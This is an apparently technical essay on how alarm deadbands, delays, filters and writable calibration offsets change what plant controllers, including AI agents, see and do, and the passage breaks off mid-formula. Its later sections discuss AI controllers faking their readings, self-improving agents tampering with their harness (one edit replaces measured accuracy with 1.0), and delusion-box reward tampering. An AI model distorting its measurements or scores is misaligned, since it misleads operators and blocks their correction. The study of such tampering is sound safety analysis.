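Policies can perform very badly under an unfamiliar delay. In *Homeward* (2026), robot policies that acted on observations 0.25 seconds old repeated movements the robot had already made, and their success rates fell by 15 to 48 percentage points. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) froze policies after training and then changed the conditions. Latency reduced scores on a simulated walking task by about two-thirds, even for the strongest algorithms in the comparison, because a balancing robot falls when corrections arrive late.

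The damage can also start abruptly. The robot in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, although its training had not varied the delay. When the researchers slowed the policy's computation from 5 milliseconds to 60, the robot jittered and performed much worse. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) proves that performance can drop this abruptly even under the best possible policy, using a constructed problem in which a delay of d steps does no harm but a delay of d + 1 steps causes a lasting loss. A small increase in filter time that did no harm is therefore weak evidence that the next increase will be safe.

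These numbers don't carry over directly to a heated vessel, because a quarter-second delay is long for a robot but negligible for a process that slow. The effect of a delay probably still depends on its length relative to the speed of the process. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) also notes that only the total of the observation, computation and execution delays matters for decisions. If the other delays are already close to the total the controller can tolerate, even a short filter may use up the remainder.

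Learned controllers can need filters too. *Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control in Experiments* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which an agent rotated two small cylinders to control a flow. The agent failed to learn a suitable policy for one cylinder until the researchers filtered the noisy sensor data. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) added a filter to a trained flow controller without retraining it, and brought its performance on noisy readings within a preset 10% margin of a comparison controller's. The filter gave each new reading a weight of one tenth, as the vessel's filter did. The other nine tenths went to a model's prediction of the next sensor values, based on the previous estimate and the controller's last action, so the estimate could keep up with changes the model predicted. A plain first-order filter with the same weight would have lagged a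 steady change by nine samples.

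## Alarm deadbands and delays

An alarm's settings determine which moments in a reading the plant reports as events. They don't change the reading itself, as a wrong range, offset or filter does. Hexagon's *Taming the Wild Alarm System, Part 3*, an article by the alarm consultant Bill Hollifield, lists three events that control systems record with a time stamp: the alarm coming on, its return to normal, and the operator's acknowledgement.

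### The alarm rule

Let y be the reading, H the alarm limit and D the deadband. If the alarm is off, it comes on when y has stayed above H for the whole on-delay. If it is on, it clears when y has stayed below H − D for the whole off-delay. Otherwise it stays as it was. The alarm's state therefore depends on earlier readings as well as the current one. At a reading of 189 °C, for example, the heated vessel's alarm could be on or off.

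Some control systems offer only one of the two delays for certain alarms, and some can apply the deadband to the alarm's activation as well as its return.

With the deadband and both delays at zero, the vessel's alarm is on whenever the reading is above 190 °C. If successive readings are 189.6, 190.3, 189.8, 190.4, 189.5 and 190.2 °C, the alarm sounds three times, although the temperature has hardly moved. With a deadband of 2.5 °C (1% of the span), it sounds once, because the reading must fall below 187.5 °C before the alarm can clear and sound again.

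Each setting can prevent larger movements from raising a new alarm. Suppose the reading is accurate and unfiltered. At 10:00 it jumps to 197 °C for 40 seconds, then falls back to 188.5 °C. From 10:03 to 10:07 it is above the limit again, peaking at 193 °C. The loop then returns it to 180 °C and holds it there until 10:20, when it rises as high as 198 °C during a four-minute excursion. The table shows the effect of each setting with the others at zero.

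| Setting | New alarms at | Excursions with no new alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Limit only | 10:00, 10:03, 10:20 | None |
| Deadband of 2.5 °C | 10:00, 10:20 | 10:03 |
| Deadband of 12.5 °C | 10:00 | 10:03, 10:20 |
| On-delay of 1 minute | 10:04, 10:21 | 10:00 |
| On-delay of 5 minutes | None | All three |
| Off-delay of 1 minute | 10:00, 10:03, 10:20 | None |
| Off-delay of 5 minutes | 10:00, 10:20 | 10:03 |

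### Deadbands that keep an alarm standing

The 12.5 °C deadband does not affect the alarm at 10:00, which still sounds at 190 °C, so a technician who tested it by raising the reading past the limit would find nothing wrong. But the alarm now clears only below 177.5 °C, and the loop holds the vessel at 180 °C, so the alarm stays active. When the vessel comes within 2 °C of the trip at 10:20, no new alarm sounds. The alarm list still has only the entry from 10:00, which the operators have probably acknowledged by then. They could still notice the rise if they looked at the temperature display, which shows 198 °C.

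A deadband can easily be made too wide by accident, especially when it is entered as a percentage. *How to reduce alarm chatter* (Control Global, 2016) gives the example of a flow measurement with a range of 100,000 and a deadband of 2% of that range, or 2,000 units. The flow normally runs at 68,000 and the high alarm is set at 69,000, so the alarm clears only below 67,000. Once it has sounded, it stays active during normal operation, and the operator gets no further alarms. The article recommends entering the deadband as an absolute value where the system allows it.

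If the deadband is set as a percentage of span, changing the range changes the deadband too. Suppose the vessel's deadband is 3.5% of its 250 °C span, so the alarm clears at 181.25 °C. If someone widens the range to 0–300 °C in both the transmitter and the control system, the reading stays correct, but the alarm now clears at 179.5 °C. The loop never lets the vessel cool to that temperature, so the next alarm will stay on indefinitely.

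ISA's *AutoQuiz*, a practice question for automation engineers, shows how to choose a deadband. A pressure is normally 50 psig on a range of 0 to 100, with a high alarm at 60 and noise of just under 2%. A 1% deadband is smaller than the noise, so the alarm would probably chatter. With a 10% deadband, the alarm would not clear until the pressure fell below its normal value. A 5% deadband would work but takes up half the gap between the normal pressure and the alarm limit, so 2% is the best of the choices.

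A re-alarm time reduces the harm from an alarm that stays on. The OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, part of a communication standard for industrial equipment, describes alarms that return to the unacknowledged state after being active for a set period, as if they had just occurred. With a re-alarm time of 15 minutes, the vessel's alarm would sound again at 10:15 and 10:30. The repeated alarms would remind operators that the alarm was still on, but would not alert them to the excursion at 10:20.

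### What the two delays hide

An on-delay suppresses the alarm for any excursion shorter than the delay, however high. The 3-minute filter in the previous section hid a one-minute jump from 185 to 200 °C, but a jump to 210 °C would have pushed the filtered reading to about 192 °C and set off the alarm. An on-delay of slightly over a minute would suppress the alarm for both jumps, and for a one-minute jump to 240 °C.

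The reading can also be above the limit most of the time without triggering an alarm. The on-delay timer restarts whenever the reading drops back, so a one-minute delay never runs out if the reading is over the limit for 50 seconds of every minute. Adnan proposes sounding the alarm when a set number of the last n samples are over the limit, even if they are not consecutive.

When a reading rises steadily, an on-delay shortens the time operators have to respond. On the previous section's ramp of 2 °C a minute, a one-minute on-delay leaves them 4 of the 5 minutes between the alarm and the trip, and adding the 3-minute filter leaves only 1. Control Global describes a common mistake in which someone raises a five-second delay to five minutes because it hasn't stopped the false alarms. With a five-minute delay, the vessel's alarm would sound just as the trip acted.

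An off-delay is safer than an on-delay because it doesn't postpone the first alarm. It turns an alarm that keeps clearing and returning into one long alarm. According to Hexagon, the off-delay should be longer than the usual time between repeats. After an operator fixes the problem, the alarm stays on until the delay runs out, which Hexagon considers acceptable for up to a couple of minutes. The risk, as with a wide deadband, is that a harmless blip sets off the alarm and a real fault follows before it clears, so the fault raises no new alarm.

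### False alarms, missed alarms and detection delay

Adnan judges alarm settings by three numbers. The false alarm rate is the share of normal operating time when the alarm is on. The missed alarm rate is the share of a fault's duration when the alarm is off. The expected detection delay is the average time from the start of a fault to the alarm, measured in samples.

An on-delay of n samples requires n consecutive samples above the limit. Suppose that the samples are independent and that each is above the limit with probability p. Let E_n be the average number of samples until the first run of n. The reading must first complete a run of n − 1, which takes E_(n−1) samples on average. The next sample completes the run with probability p. Otherwise the count starts again from zero. Therefore

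E_n = E_(n−1) + 1 + (1 − p)E_n

which rearranges to E_n = (E_(n−1) + 1)/p. Since E_0 is zero,

E_n = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^n = (1 − p^n)/(p^n(1 − p))

The table gives the average number of samples until the alarm sounds. The 5% row represents normal operation with some noise, and the other rows represent a weak fault and a clear one.

| Chance that a sample is above the limit | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 |
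|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 8,420 | 3.4 million |
| 50% | 2 | 14 | 62 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 3.7 | 6.9 |

Requiring three consecutive samples above the limit instead of one cuts false alarms from one in 20 samples to one in about 8,400, and adds less than three samples to the average time to detect a clear fault. If the input block samples the vessel every 20 seconds, false alarms drop from one every 7 minutes to one every two days, while average detection time rises from 22 seconds to 74. The delay is much longer for weak faults. A fault that puts only half the samples above the limit takes nearly 5 minutes to detect when three consecutive samples are required, and more than 20 minutes when five are required.

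Adnan defines the delay slightly differently. It is zero if the first faulty sample raises the alarm, and a run may already have begun when the fault starts. With n = 3 and p rising from 0.05 to 0.9 at the fault, this gives a delay of 2.66 samples instead of 3.7. Adnan also defines the false alarm rate as a share of time rather than a waiting time. It equals p^n, which is 1 in 8,000 for p = 0.05.

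The on-delay raises the missed alarm rate from 10% to 27%, because a single low sample clears the alarm and three high samples in a row are then needed to raise it again. Adding an off-delay of three samples cuts the missed alarm rate to about 0.3% but raises the false alarm rate to 1 in 2,500. One of Adnan's design examples uses equal on- and off-delays, with limits of 4% false alarms, 3% missed alarms and a detection delay of 6 samples. Only a delay setting of four samples meets all three limits. With three, both error rates are 6.4%, and with five, detection takes 7.7 samples.

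The detection delay can be misleading on its own. In another of Adnan's examples, normal readings have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm limit is 1.5. Widening the deadband from 1 to 4 cuts the expected detection delay from 0.65 samples to 0.08, but the alarm then clears only below −2.5, which normal readings rarely reach. By Adnan's formula for the false alarm rate, the alarm would be on for about 91% of normal operation. Most faults would therefore count as detected immediately because the alarm was already on when they began, and the operators would get no new alert.

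### Correlated readings

Adnan acknowledges that assuming independent samples is somewhat restrictive. A vessel of hot liquid can't change much in 20 seconds, so if one sample is above the limit, the next usually is too.

Suppose 5% of normal samples are still above the limit, but each of them has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Without an on-delay, a reading that starts below the limit takes 95 samples on average to set off a false alarm, because the high samples now come in clusters. With n = 3 it takes about 151. The on-delay therefore reduces false alarms by only about a third, while the formula for independent samples predicts a 421-fold reduction. An engineer relying on that formula would expect one false alarm every two days but get one every 50 minutes.

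Engineers can avoid the assumption by using the plant's own alarm records. Hexagon's method is to measure how long each past alarm lasted and how soon the next one followed, then count how many of them a given delay would have removed. For one alarm with thousands of past occurrences, the results were:

| Delay | Alarms removed by an on-delay | Alarms removed by an off-delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 77.7% | 19.7% |
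| 15 s | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| 30 s | 96.5% | 64.1% |
| 60 s | 98.5% | 72.2% |
| 120 s | 99.2% | 77.2% |

An on-delay of 15 seconds gives most of the benefit of a longer one. Some of the remaining alarms lasted several minutes, and these are the most likely to need a response. The records show how many alarms a delay would remove, but someone still has to check that none of those mattered.

Hexagon calls delays a band-aid, since they don't fix whatever causes the chatter. In one chemical plant, the sensor for the control room's loss-of-air-pressure alarm was right above the exit door, so the alarm went off whenever someone used the door. An on-delay of about 20 seconds would have stopped this, but the proper fix was to move the sensor.

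### Starting values and the ISA-18.2 standard

Engineers often start from published values and then adjust them. *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a white paper from the vendor Siemens, attributes the following values to ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard on alarm management.

| Signal | Deadband (share of range) | On-delay or off-delay |
|---|---|---|
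| Flow | 5% | 15 s |
| Level | 5% | 60 s |
| Pressure | 2% | 15 s |
| Temperature | 1% | 60 s |

For the vessel, this means a deadband of 2.5 °C and a delay of one minute.

Published tables give different deadbands for level. Hexagon also gives 5%, but Musa, in a blog post for the safety consultancy exida, gives 2% and credits it to EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. EEMUA (2024) has since published a fourth edition, so the 2% may come from an older one. In a tank with a 10-metre range, the two deadbands are 50 cm and 20 cm. If the normal level is 40 cm below the high alarm, the alarm would clear when the level returned to normal with the smaller deadband, but stay on with the larger one.

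Siemens' table gives 60 seconds for both the on-delay and the off-delay, but Hexagon warns that on-delays of more than 30 seconds to a minute need great caution, even for low-priority alarms. On the vessel, 60 seconds is safer as an off-delay than as an on-delay.

ISA-18.2 mostly covers how a plant should manage its alarms. It defines an alarm as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response, so a signal that needs no response should not be an alarm. Plants first write down their general approach, then review each proposed alarm, a step the standard calls rationalization. Later stages cover detailed design, testing, operation, maintenance, monitoring, audits and the approval of changes. Musa notes that the standard also requires control systems to offer a deadband function.

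ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024), a technical report that accompanies the standard, offers guidance but doesn't guarantee that following it will prevent alarm problems. It assumes that rationalization has fixed each alarm's limit and priority before engineers choose its deadband and delays. This order makes sense because the limit determines how much time the operator has to respond, and the delay uses some of that time. The City of Tulsa's *Alarm Standard*, which follows ISA-18.2, keeps the on-delay, off-delay and deadband in the same database record as the limit and the time available to respond, so anyone proposing a longer delay can compare it with that time.

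### Milford Haven and Buncefield

In 1994, an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. According to Adnan, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the ten minutes before the explosion, about one every two seconds. The plant had configured 87% of its alarms as high priority, so priority was little help in finding the important ones. The operators didn't recognise that an outlet valve was stuck. They gave up on the alarm system during the upset because it hindered more than it helped, according to Siemens' paper.

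According to Dunn and Sands in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, one operator can manage at most about 12 alarms an hour. At that rate, Milford Haven's 275 alarms would take two operators more than 11 hours. Deadbands and delays would only have removed the repeats. Musa estimates that repeats make up around half of all alarms on a typical plant. Even if that were true of Milford Haven, removing them would have left one alarm every four seconds. The plant also needed fewer alarms and better priorities.

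The opposite happened at the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, where no alarm sounded. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards, describes a tank filling with petrol overnight. At 3:05 a.m. its level gauge stuck while the tank kept filling. The tank had three alarms at successively higher levels, but all three used this gauge, and the stuck reading was below the lowest. Control room staff normally relied on alarms to tell them when to act, so nobody noticed. Petrol began to overflow by 5:37 a.m., and the vapour exploded shortly after 6. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

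An independent switch should have stopped the filling. It needed a padlock to hold a lever in its working position, but the installers seem to have thought the padlock only prevented tampering, and they left it off.

No deadband or delay setting could have made the three alarms sound, because the reading never reached their limits. A fourth high-level alarm on the same gauge wouldn't have helped either. A transmitter range that ends below the alarm limit also keeps the reading from reaching it, as in the example of the vessel with a range of 0–185 °C. An alarm for a level that stops rising during a delivery might have caught the stuck gauge. The gauge had stuck intermittently since a service that August, and neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractor had responded effectively.

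### Alarms as inputs to an AI controller

An operator may glance at a trend and notice something that set off no alarm, but an AI controller that runs only when an event triggers it cannot.

*From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a system for recovering from plant faults in which an ordinary program, without a language model, monitors sensor, actuator, alarm and event signals. Normal operation continues until the program detects a fault. It then starts a recovery process in which language-model agents plan corrective actions. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), each agent controls one piece of equipment, and predefined events report changes in that equipment's state. These systems need not rely on plant alarms alone, but where an alarm triggers the agent, the alarm's limit, deadband and delays determine which events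 reach the agent.

Suppose an agent runs whenever the vessel's high alarm sounds. In the half hour from 10:00, it would run three times with the limit alone, once with the 12.5 °C deadband, and never with the five-minute on-delay. The temperature it receives on each run may be accurate, but with the wide deadband it receives no input after 10:00, whether the vessel stays at 180 °C or climbs to 198 °C.

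Checking the agent's actions doesn't solve this. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an external validator check every recovery action before the plant carries it out. That protects against bad proposals, but the validator has nothing to check if no event starts the agent.

The settings can also bias what an agent learns. With a one-minute on-delay, its alarm history contains only excursions that lasted at least a minute. If it used this history to estimate how often the vessel overheats, it would miss every shorter spike, including any that nearly reached the trip.

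An alarm's deadband only changes when the alarm clears, but it can affect the temperature of the liquid if the agent acts on the alarm. Suppose the agent is told to reduce the steam until the alarm clears. With a deadband of 2.5 °C, it would stop cooling the vessel just under 187.5 °C, but with 12.5 °C it would continue to just under 177.5 °C, which is below the normal setpoint. A long off-delay would have a similar effect, because the agent would keep the steam low for the length of the delay after the reading had returned to normal.

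There are good reasons to suppress some events for an agent too. A chattering alarm could start it several times a minute, and if planning takes longer than the gap between alarms, it would either fall behind or keep abandoning its plans. An agent that can write the alarm settings could stop these interruptions itself by widening the deadband. That might be sensible maintenance, but it would also change when the agent runs next. (Whether it might do this just to reduce the number of alarms is a question about its incentives.)

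One safeguard is to run the agent on a timer as well as on alarms. If it ran every three minutes, it would catch both of the four-minute excursions whatever the alarm settings were. The 40-second jump to 197 °C could still fall between two runs, unless the agent also received the highest reading since its last run.

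## Why a changed measurement amounts to a changed controller

An agent that reduces the steam until an alarm clears will cool the vessel further if someone widens the alarm's deadband, although nobody has edited the agent. Other measurement settings can change a controller's behaviour in the same indirect way. A controller receives readings rather than the true state, so its output is

u = C(h(x; θ))

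Here u is the valve opening, C is the controller's program or trained weights, and h is the observation function with settings θ. People usually call C the controller, but the valve opening at a given true temperature depends on both C and h, so a write to θ can change it. With a gain of 2 and a bias of 50%, the proportional controller opens the valve to 50% at a true 180 °C. After the offset is changed by −5 °C, it opens the valve to 54% at the same temperature. Someone who could see only the liquid and the valve couldn't tell whether C or θ had changed.

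The argument fails if C corrects for the write. A controller that writes an offset of −5 °C and then adds 5 °C to every reading will move the valve exactly as before, though the operators' screen will still be wrong. Animals and robots make similar corrections when they move their sensors. Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, explain that animals and robots must track a sensor's state to separate the effects of their own movements from changes in the world. An ordinary PID loop makes no such correction. A learned policy could make it only if its inputs or memory included information about the offset.

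### Which controller edits match which writes

Each write in the table has the same effect on the valve as an edit to the controller, within limits.

| Write to a measurement setting | Matching edit to the controller | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Offset of −5 °C | Raise the setpoint by 5 °C | The controller treats setpoint and reading differently |
| Span halved in both the transmitter and the control system | Double both the proportional and the integral response to each degree of error | The reading reaches the end of the new range |
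| 3-minute filter | Put the same filter on the controller's input | None for the valve, but the screen and alarms lag too |
| Deadband widened from 2.5 to 12.5 °C | Tell the agent to stop cooling at 177.5 °C instead of 187.5 °C | The agent doesn't act on the alarm |

*Feedback Fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides by Åström (2020), gives the formulas for the offset. Let P describe how the process responds to the valve, and C how the controller responds to the error. A setpoint change then affects the true temperature through PC/(1 + PC) and the valve through C/(1 + PC). A measurement error affects them through the same expressions with the opposite sign. An offset of −5 °C therefore changes the liquid's temperature and the valve position just as a 5 °C setpoint increase would, both during the transition and afterwards.

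This holds if the controller acts only on the difference between setpoint and reading. Åström also covers controllers that pass the setpoint through an extra block, which can soften the response to a new setpoint. An offset in the reading bypasses that block, so the valve reacts to it at full strength. It would also bypass a limit on the setpoint's size or rate of change. A learned policy that takes the setpoint and the reading as separate inputs might respond differently to an offset than to the matching setpoint change, even after the vessel settles.

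A filter and a lower gain can both make a controller slower, but their effects often differ. A lower gain weakens the response to every error, while a filter delays the response to a fast error and leaves the response to a lasting one intact. The delay from the 3-minute filter made the vessel oscillate.

### What remains after a restart

Suppose engineers learn from a laboratory sample that the vessel is running hot, and they suspect the AI controller. Its weights match the approved copy, the setpoint is still 180 °C, and the tuning is unchanged. Restarting the controller doesn't help, so they replace the model with last month's version. The vessel still settles at 185 °C because the calibration offset is in the transmitter.

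Transmitters keep their settings when the power is off. Rosemount's (2011) manual for its 848T transmitter lists one parameter that saves all these settings immediately and another that counts the memory blocks changed since the last save. Restoring the old model would undo an edit to the controller's weights, but it would not undo a change to the transmitter's settings, which someone has to find and reverse separately.

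The offset also gives a wrong reading to all other users of the sensor, including the operators and any other controllers. An edit to C would have changed one controller and left the other users with accurate readings.

### Why a sensor can't reveal its own offset

Let the true temperature be x and the offset c, so the reading is x + c. Now suppose the temperature was really x + s, for any number s, and the offset was c − s. The reading would be

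(x + s) + (c − s) = x + c

which is the same. This is true at every moment, so the two histories produce identical records however long the sensor runs. Random noise doesn't help, because it would look the same in both. No calculation on these readings alone can determine c.

A controller may therefore lose the evidence that would lead it to undo its own change. A mistaken setpoint of 185 °C would show in the readings, but after the offset change nothing seems to need correcting. The controller could learn from a log entry that it had changed the offset by −5 °C, but not whether the sensor had been reading 5 °C high beforehand.

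With a second sensor, engineers can subtract one reading, x + c₂, from the other, x + c₁, which cancels the unknown temperature x and leaves c₁ − c₂. A difference of 5 °C means that at least one sensor is wrong. To tell which one, engineers need either a sensor they trust, such as one checked recently, or a third sensor and the assumption that only one has failed. The ambiguity returns if the controller can write all the offsets, because changing them all by the same amount leaves every difference the same.

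Control engineers can also separate the two histories with a process model that treats the offset as one more unknown to estimate. *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries* (2015) adds the unknown bias of a voltage sensor to the quantities that describe the battery, such as its charge. In that model the bias stays constant whatever the charging current. But an AI controller with write access to the offset can change it directly, so a model for the vessel would need to include those writes.

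Each percentage point of valve opening raises the vessel's temperature by 2.5 °C. Suppose the valve normally has to be 50% open to hold the vessel at 180 °C. After the write, the reading is 180 °C but the valve is 52% open. The model predicts 185 °C for that opening, and the 5 °C difference between the prediction and the reading shows the offset.

But colder liquid flowing in could also explain the 52%. If it would otherwise lower the final temperature by 5 °C, the valve would need those 2 points to keep the vessel at a true 180 °C. The model can find the offset only if something else, such as an inlet sensor, rules this out. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) notes that an estimator can't recover more constant disturbances than there are measured outputs. With one temperature sensor, it can therefore identify an unknown offset or an unknown load,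 but not both.

For some processes, even a perfect model can't reveal a constant measurement offset. If pumps set the flow into and out of a tank, the flows determine how fast the level changes but not the level itself. Adding 20 cm to every level leaves the model's equations unchanged. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) excludes processes of this kind from its method because a constant measurement disturbance would be indistinguishable from the process's own behaviour.

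### Retraining on altered records

So far, the write has not changed C. If engineers later retrain the controller on the plant's records, the offset can also affect its weights.

Some controllers learn from their own records. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies that cut energy use by about 9% and 13% at two facilities. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the team retrained the model every day on all the data collected so far, adding about ten thousand examples a month. The model's outputs covered energy use and 24 constraints on future sensor readings.

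Suppose the vessel's controller learns this way and can also write the offset. It has six months of accurate records when the −5 °C offset begins. Its model predicts the average reading for each valve opening, and each month adds the same number of records at similar openings and loads. After one month with the offset, a seventh of the records are 5 °C low, so the predictions are about 0.7 °C too low. After six months with the offset, half the records are low, and the predictions are 2.5 °C too low.

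Retraining has meanwhile narrowed the gap between the model and the sensor from 5 °C to 2.5 °C, and as the gap slowly closes, the offset becomes harder to detect. If a technician then corrects the transmitter, the model keeps its 2.5 °C error until new records gradually reduce it or engineers remove the bad records.

Research on performative prediction studies a similar loop. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how deploying a model shifts the data, so that the model is probably no longer the best one for the new data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add changes in the data that would have happened without the model, and analyse when repeated retraining can keep up with both kinds of change. The vessel's readings also change in both ways, since the sensor ages whatever the controller does. However, a model that keeps fitting the readings may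 still be getting worse at predicting the true temperature.

The controller also affects which conditions are recorded. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) that an agent's current policy determines what it encounters, which can limit the evidence for later learning. A loop that always holds the reading at 180 °C records little about how the vessel behaves at other temperatures.

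### An audit of self-improving agents

Some language-model agents improve themselves by rewriting their harness, the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and tests. The model's weights can stay the same. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for edits that made an agent appear better without improving it, or that broke rules such as those on access and record-keeping. In one mostly harmless edit, two lines replaced the measured accuracy with a fixed 1.0 before it was saved.

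To test possible auditors, the researchers had a language model insert pairs of edits into real harness changes. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and appeared to have the same purpose, but only one was tampering. They then gave the altered code to eight language models. The best, Claude Opus 5, correctly classified 90.4% of the edits when told where to look. Finding the tampering unaided was harder, and the models found between 24.8% and 86.7% of it.

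Wang and colleagues chose the cheaper GPT 5.6 Luna for the audit. It had located 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless counterparts. They ran it on published records from four self-improving systems and from ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but not its own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings still present in the final best agent (average) |
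|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Records insufficient |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some edits from the first ten iterations lasted to the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. Later versions inherited them, much as a replacement model inherits the offset already set in a transmitter.

The exact rates are uncertain. One iteration can contain many edits, and if ten of them each had an independent 6.3% chance of a false flag, 48% of clean iterations would have at least one finding. Ordinary edits may be easier to clear than the planted clean edits, which were designed to resemble tampering. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it can undercount tampering as well as overcount it. The researchers checked a sample of its findings by hand. Their definition of tampering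 doesn't depend on what the model intended.

Unlike a plant controller, the systems had the job of editing the harness. They kept the versions that scored best, so an edit that inflated the score could help a version survive. Transmitter settings aren't selected this way unless the plant adds such a step, for example by keeping whichever controller has the best recorded performance.

### Is it self-modification?

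If an AI controller is just its weights, changing a measurement does not change the controller. The transmitter is bolted to a pipe, other people use it, and it was there before the model. Reinforcement learning usually treats a robot's sensors, and even its motors, as part of the environment. On this view, writing a new calibration offset is an action on the outside world, like opening a valve.

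Sensors are usually placed outside the agent's boundary because the agent can't change them at will. A writable offset weakens that reason, since the controller can set it to any value the transmitter accepts. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification by function, as altering the components that govern an agent's own learning and decision-making. By the composition argument, the vessel's offset is such a component. The paper also warns that an agent's edits can preserve its short-term performance while weakening later correction. An offset that keeps the reading at setpoint fits that description. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, also counts changes to the software around a model as self-modification, so researchers already use the term for more than changes to weights.

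The functional definition can be too broad, though. Turning a camera also changes what a robot will do in a given physical state, and few people would call that self-modification. Writing a calibration offset is different mainly because the change lasts and because other users of the measurement, and often the controller itself, still treat the measurement as unchanged.

There may be no neutral way to decide where the controller's boundary lies. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, and that whether something counts as an agent depends on choices such as where to draw the boundary. The argument is philosophical, not a formal proof.

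Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that mathematical guarantees about an agent can depend on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. For example, software that plays video games often shrinks the screen image first. This step can count as part of the agent or part of the game, and the software plays identically either way. In a small example, the agent meets two situations equally often, one worth a reward of 1 and the other 0, and its model predicts 0.5 for both. The actual average reward is 0.5 wherever we draw the boundary, but a standard theorem guarantees at least 0.5 if the environment includes the step that merges the two situations, and only at least −0.5 if the agent includes it.

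The choice of boundary affects which rules apply, though not the temperature of the liquid in the vessel. If engineers enforce a ban on self-modification by comparing weights, the ban would allow the offset write. A ban on functional changes would prohibit it, but would also prohibit a justified recalibration. Similarly, if engineers safety-tested the controller with a half-minute filter, their results apply to that combination of C and θ, so switching to a 3-minute filter is a reason to test again even though the weights are identical.

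## When a controller gains by distorting its own readings

An AI controller has no reason to falsify a reading if its score depends on the true temperature, as it would if the score came from daily laboratory tests of the vessel's product. The controller could still benefit from changing its measurement settings, but only by learning more about the liquid. For example, it might use a 3-minute filter to remove noise while the vessel is steady, then switch to a half-minute filter during an upset, when lag matters more.

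*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) describes controlled sensing as choosing how noisy the observations will be without influencing the process itself, as when a radar switches between measurement modes. The cost at each step is c(x, u), where x is the true state and u is the action, so making the observations look better does not reduce it.

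Suppose a controller does well with a distorted reading F(y). If it received the accurate reading y instead, it could calculate F(y) and act as before. The accurate reading is therefore at least as useful, provided the calculation takes no time or resources and nobody else acts on the reading.

Measuring less can be harmless too. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, let simulated agents choose at each step whether to take a measurement or rely on their own predictions. In a frozen lake task, reaching the goal earned 1 point and each position measurement subtracted 0.01. As their predictions improved, the agents took fewer measurements, and they learned about as fast as agents that measured at every step. The reward always depended on the agent's true position, so skipping a measurement avoided the deduction but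 couldn't make a failure count as a success.

If the score comes from the reading instead, a false reading can be worth more than an accurate one.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and alters the agent's observations however the agent chooses:

o_t = d(a_t, o_t^e)

Here o_t^e is the observation the world produces, and o_t is the one the agent receives. The action a_t includes the program d the box runs. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use the box.

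A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, between 0 and 1, as part of the observation, so it would program the box to show a reward of 1. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If it gives the box a probability of P, using it is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), where r̄ is the reward the agent expects to earn honestly if the box does exist. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is 67% for an r̄ of 0.5 and 91% for an r̄ of 0.9. An agent that is already doing well has less to gain. (For a controller connected to a transmitter there is little doubt, because the manual lists the write commands.)

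A goal-seeking agent would fake the observations that count as success. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If the honest route takes ten steps and the fake one takes two, the agent would take the fake route whenever its chance of working is above 1 in 256. A prediction-seeking agent would make its observations constant, because they would then be easy to predict.

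Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, since it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. But it would make a poor plant controller because it would keep experimenting on the vessel.

The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of the observation accurate, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations themselves, so they lose accurate information about the environment. Ring and Orseau point out that this loss becomes dangerous if the environment can damage the agent's code, because the agent then needs that information to protect itself.

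A transmitter is a much weaker delusion box. It can shift, stretch, smooth or cap a reading, but it usually can't improve the controller's score while keeping the temperature reading accurate, because both come from the same number.

### The intended range of a setting

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a model closer to a real plant:

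O_t = O(S_t; Θ_t^O)

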